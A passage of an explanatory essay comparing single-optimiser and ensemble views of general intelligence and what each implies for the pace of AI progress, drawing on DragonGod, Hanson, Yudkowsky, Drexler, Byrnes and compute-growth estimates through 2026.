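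Most of that difference comes from what the network learns from its data. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, there are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so it takes about 17.3 bits to specify a randomly chosen subtask and about 8,650 bits to specify all 500. With 5,000 subtasks, the training program would be one character longer, but a network that mastered them all would have to learn about 86,500 bits from its examples.

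## What does each view predict about the pace of AI progress?

If a learner has to master every domain separately, machines that outdo people at everything could be a long way off. DragonGod's main reason for asking whether general intelligence is composite was to predict "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about whether this will take days or decades. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* concludes that takeoff would be much slower under the ensemble hypothesis, for these reasons:

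1. Getting better at prediction in one domain doesn't reliably help in others, so a good predictor of everything has to learn every domain.
2. Within a domain, each further gain in accuracy is worth far less than the one before.
3. A general improvement in prediction therefore pays no better than an improvement in a single domain.
4. Investors find better uses for their money, such as energy, and strongly superhuman AI arrives very late or never.

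Under the single-optimiser hypothesis, by contrast, one improvement would raise performance in every domain, including new ones. Greater intelligence would then be profitable enough to attract more investment.

### What better predictions are worth

The claim about shrinking returns comes from an analysis of bets, such as selling insurance. Suppose an insurer pays out $1 million on a claim, and customers will pay at most $100,000 for the policy. If the insurer can only find customers with a 10 percent risk of claiming, it breaks even. If it can predict well enough to find customers with a 1 percent risk, it makes an average of $90,000 on each. Finding customers with a 0.1 percent risk adds $9,000 to that average, and finding customers with a 0.01 percent risk adds another $900. However accurate the insurer becomes, it can't make more than $100,000 per policy.

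Part of this decline comes from the scale, which counts every tenfold cut in risk as an equal step. The return is constant when risk is measured in percentage points, because each point is worth $10,000. To show that investment stops paying, we would also need to know what each tenfold cut costs.

DragonGod acknowledges that the result isn't general, and that accuracy can have sharply rising returns in winner-take-all contests. Long jobs are another exception. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A worker who gets 90 percent of steps right almost never finishes. At 99 percent, the worker finishes 37 percent of jobs, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of them, so the second improvement is worth more than the first. At 99.99 percent, the worker can also finish 37 percent of jobs with 10,000 steps. Each tenfold cut in errors makes jobs ten times as long feasible, so returns don't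 diminish as long as there are longer jobs worth doing.

A commenter on the post objected that the value of a bet depends on who is on the other side. Returns to ability would then follow an S-curve, rising steeply as a machine approaches its rivals' level and flattening once it is well ahead. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect 9 percent of the available points, an equal player 50 percent, a player 400 points above 91 percent, and one 800 points above 99 percent. So an AI that competes only with people might gain little from being far better than them. If it competes with other AIs, the steep part of the curve shifts to higher levels of ability as they improve.

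Even if every domain worked like insurance, the two hypotheses would differ less than DragonGod suggests. With 1,000 such domains, a general improvement would be worth 1,000 times as much as an improvement in one domain, but each general improvement would still be worth only a tenth as much as the one before it. The gap between the worlds the two hypotheses describe would therefore level off, whereas DragonGod expects it to keep widening.

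### A thousand domains in three years

Another commenter asked why a machine couldn't learn all the domains, especially if it could run in parallel. Learning them all would take more resources than learning one, but how much longer it would take depends on how fast resources grow.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third. Together, these increase effective compute about 11 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They stress that each figure is uncertain.

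Suppose the world contains 1,000 domains that share nothing and each take the same amount of training. A single optimiser with perfect transfer has to learn only one of them, while an ensemble needs 1,000 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the ensemble is three years behind. With a million domains, it is six years behind.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Delay for 1,000 domains |
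|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times | 3 years |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 5.2 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 17 years |

The delay is long only if spending stops growing and algorithms stop improving. DragonGod's argument predicts that spending will dry up, but spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or nearly 10,000-fold in total.

This calculation leaves out data and experiments, which could matter more than compute. A machine can play a million games of chess overnight, but it can't find out overnight whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years. If many domains depend on slow experiments, as medicine does, learning them in parallel still helps, but the slowest experiments limit how quickly the whole process can finish.

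The reader who distinguished three kinds of agent pointed out that improving the process that makes specialists helps in every domain where it makes one. In the example, halving the compute this process needs per domain would shorten the delay by three to four months. Developers could repeat such improvements, and each would apply to every domain the machine hadn't yet learned. Separate domains therefore imply slow progress only if the process that learns them is also slow to improve.

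### One insight or thousands of small ones?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about a related question in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson thought this very unlikely.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually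 come from a large community.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved too little of the work. If a tool makes editing 50 percent better, but editing accounts for only 5 percent of a team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent. If the tool makes the same improvement to something that accounts for half of the team's performance, the team improves by 25 percent and is more likely to find further improvements. If every 1 percent gain leads to another of 0.5 percent, which leads to one of 0.25 percent, and so on, the total never exceeds about 2 percent. But if every 1 percent gain leads to another of 1.1 percent, progress accelerates until something else limits it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

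Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a mind mostly consists of. Hanson compared a mind to a city. Someone could design a better street plan than New York's, but few people would move to the new city, because New York's value lies mainly in what it already contains. He thought minds likewise depend mostly on the many things they know, which they acquire gradually. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with inputs and outputs, and thought small differences in design could matter a lot, as they seem to between chimpanzees and people. He also thought there might be master tricks for acquiring knowledge faster, such as the scientific method.

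Neither position depends on whether general intelligence is composite. Yudkowsky thought human abilities came from many specialised systems working together, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers. He could therefore expect sudden progress from a mind with many parts once the right ones were in place. Conversely, Hanson's thousands of small insights could all be improvements to one general learning method.

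### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which general intelligence is a collection of services for tasks such as translating, planning and testing software. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* explains that doing a task well and learning to do it well are separate services in this model. A company could use the learning service to produce a face matcher that wouldn't need to be able to learn anything else.

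Drexler's services are close to DragonGod's ensemble, with the work divided among products instead of parts of one mind. But Drexler didn't infer that progress would be slow. Some services develop and upgrade others, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. He thought that by the time anyone could easily build strongly self-modifying agents, the world would probably already have "general superintelligent-level capabilities" in the form of services.

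Critics doubted that the services would stay separate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected the services to arrive first, but thought a single system would eventually outperform them at most tasks, because deep learning had usually worked better when one network learned a whole job. Another critic argued that combining the services would be more efficient if many of them needed similar abilities. Hanson answered that people had long overestimated how far firms would merge, and that beginners similarly overestimate large software systems with little internal structure.

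Since 2019, developers have mostly trained large general models and then adapted them to particular uses, which supports the critics' view of the resources learning requires. Suppose a general model takes 1,000 units of resources to train and one more to adapt to each task. Covering 1,000 tasks then takes 2,000 units, compared with a million if each task needed its own model trained from scratch at 1,000 units. Little is automated until the general model exists, and then automation spreads quickly. The adapted products can still be specialised, as Drexler expected, although they share most of what they have learned.

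### A simple core still to be found

Steven Byrnes, who thinks the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, made a much more dramatic forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and that developers make up for its absence in language models with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

Byrnes guesses that with the right algorithm, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 further person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. The jump would be sudden even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

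Byrnes starts from the fact that eight billion people share basically one brain design. An ordinary person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without needing a different brain design. He expects one AI design to learn robotics or industrial design in the same way, without a separate research project for each.

The operator still has to learn each specific skill, and may develop specialised circuits for it, so this forecast fits an agent that makes its own specialists. DragonGod and Byrnes therefore reach opposite conclusions about pace from fairly similar pictures of human learning. DragonGod emphasises that each skill has to be learned separately, while Byrnes focuses on how easy it might be to learn one.

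Byrnes argues that a long history of failure to find such a valuable algorithm doesn't mean there is none to find. He admits that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but points out that it took people a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which fits his argument. He expects language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI only as research tools, much as Google and programming libraries do.

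Byrnes also predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. A model that did so would refute this prediction, but good results on shorter tasks only make it less likely.

### The record to December 2026

The leading AI systems now work across many fields, though a commenter on DragonGod's post had observed that AI systems tended to be fairly specialised in practice. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In software, it translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and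 found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. In medicine, teams of AI agents held tournaments between ideas for new uses of existing drugs.

This is strong evidence against the very slow progress DragonGod inferred from the ensemble hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because the inference had several gaps. The record doesn't show a small team suddenly overtaking everyone else either. OpenAI and Anthropic both published computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Tamindir reported. Genewein and colleagues say that work of this kind still takes a lot of money and computation.

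Hanson was largely right about where improvements come from. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms have become more efficient mostly through incremental changes, and less through breakthroughs such as the transformer. If each change saved 2 percent, tripling efficiency in a year would take about 55 of them. But a better way of training a network can help with chess, medicine and code at once, which means that many small insights can all improve the same procedure.

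Training on many subjects also explains part of the record. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to take more computation than the initial training on text. If developers add exercises in mathematics, programming and medicine in the same year, all three can improve without helping each other. The common factor behind the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't rule this out. In the transfer experiments, training on one subject sometimes helped others and sometimes harmed them.

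It would be more informative if a model solved a kind of problem its developers hadn't trained it for, but that wouldn't settle the question either. For example, a general-purpose model might break an old cipher by writing a program that tests possible keys. That program is a narrow optimiser for the cipher, so a general ability to make narrow optimisers would explain the success as well as a single procedure would.

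Teams of AI agents are usually less like an ensemble than they look. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in such teams is often superficial, because developers give different instructions to copies of one general model. The teams gain mostly by working on many things at once. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is inherently social and plural, and cites findings that advanced models reason more accurately by simulating several agents internally. But those simulated agents share one trained network, and they might divide problems into the same roles, such as proposing and criticising, in every domain.

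Most of what has happened so far fits both views:

| Observation | If one procedure does most of the work | If many specialists do |
|---|---|---|
| Many fields advance in the same year | The procedure improved | Developers trained specialists in all of them |
| Efficiency grows through many small changes | The changes improve a shared method | The changes improve separate tools |
| A model is better in some fields than others | It had more or better data there | It has better specialists there |
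| A team of agents beats one agent | More copies can search at once | The agents divide the work by skill |

Developers could distinguish between these explanations by training two models with the same data and amount of computation, one using an older method and the other a newer one. If the newer method helped about equally in every field, including those rare in the data, the shared procedure would have improved. If it helped in only a few fields, the many small changes would look more like Hanson's separate tools.
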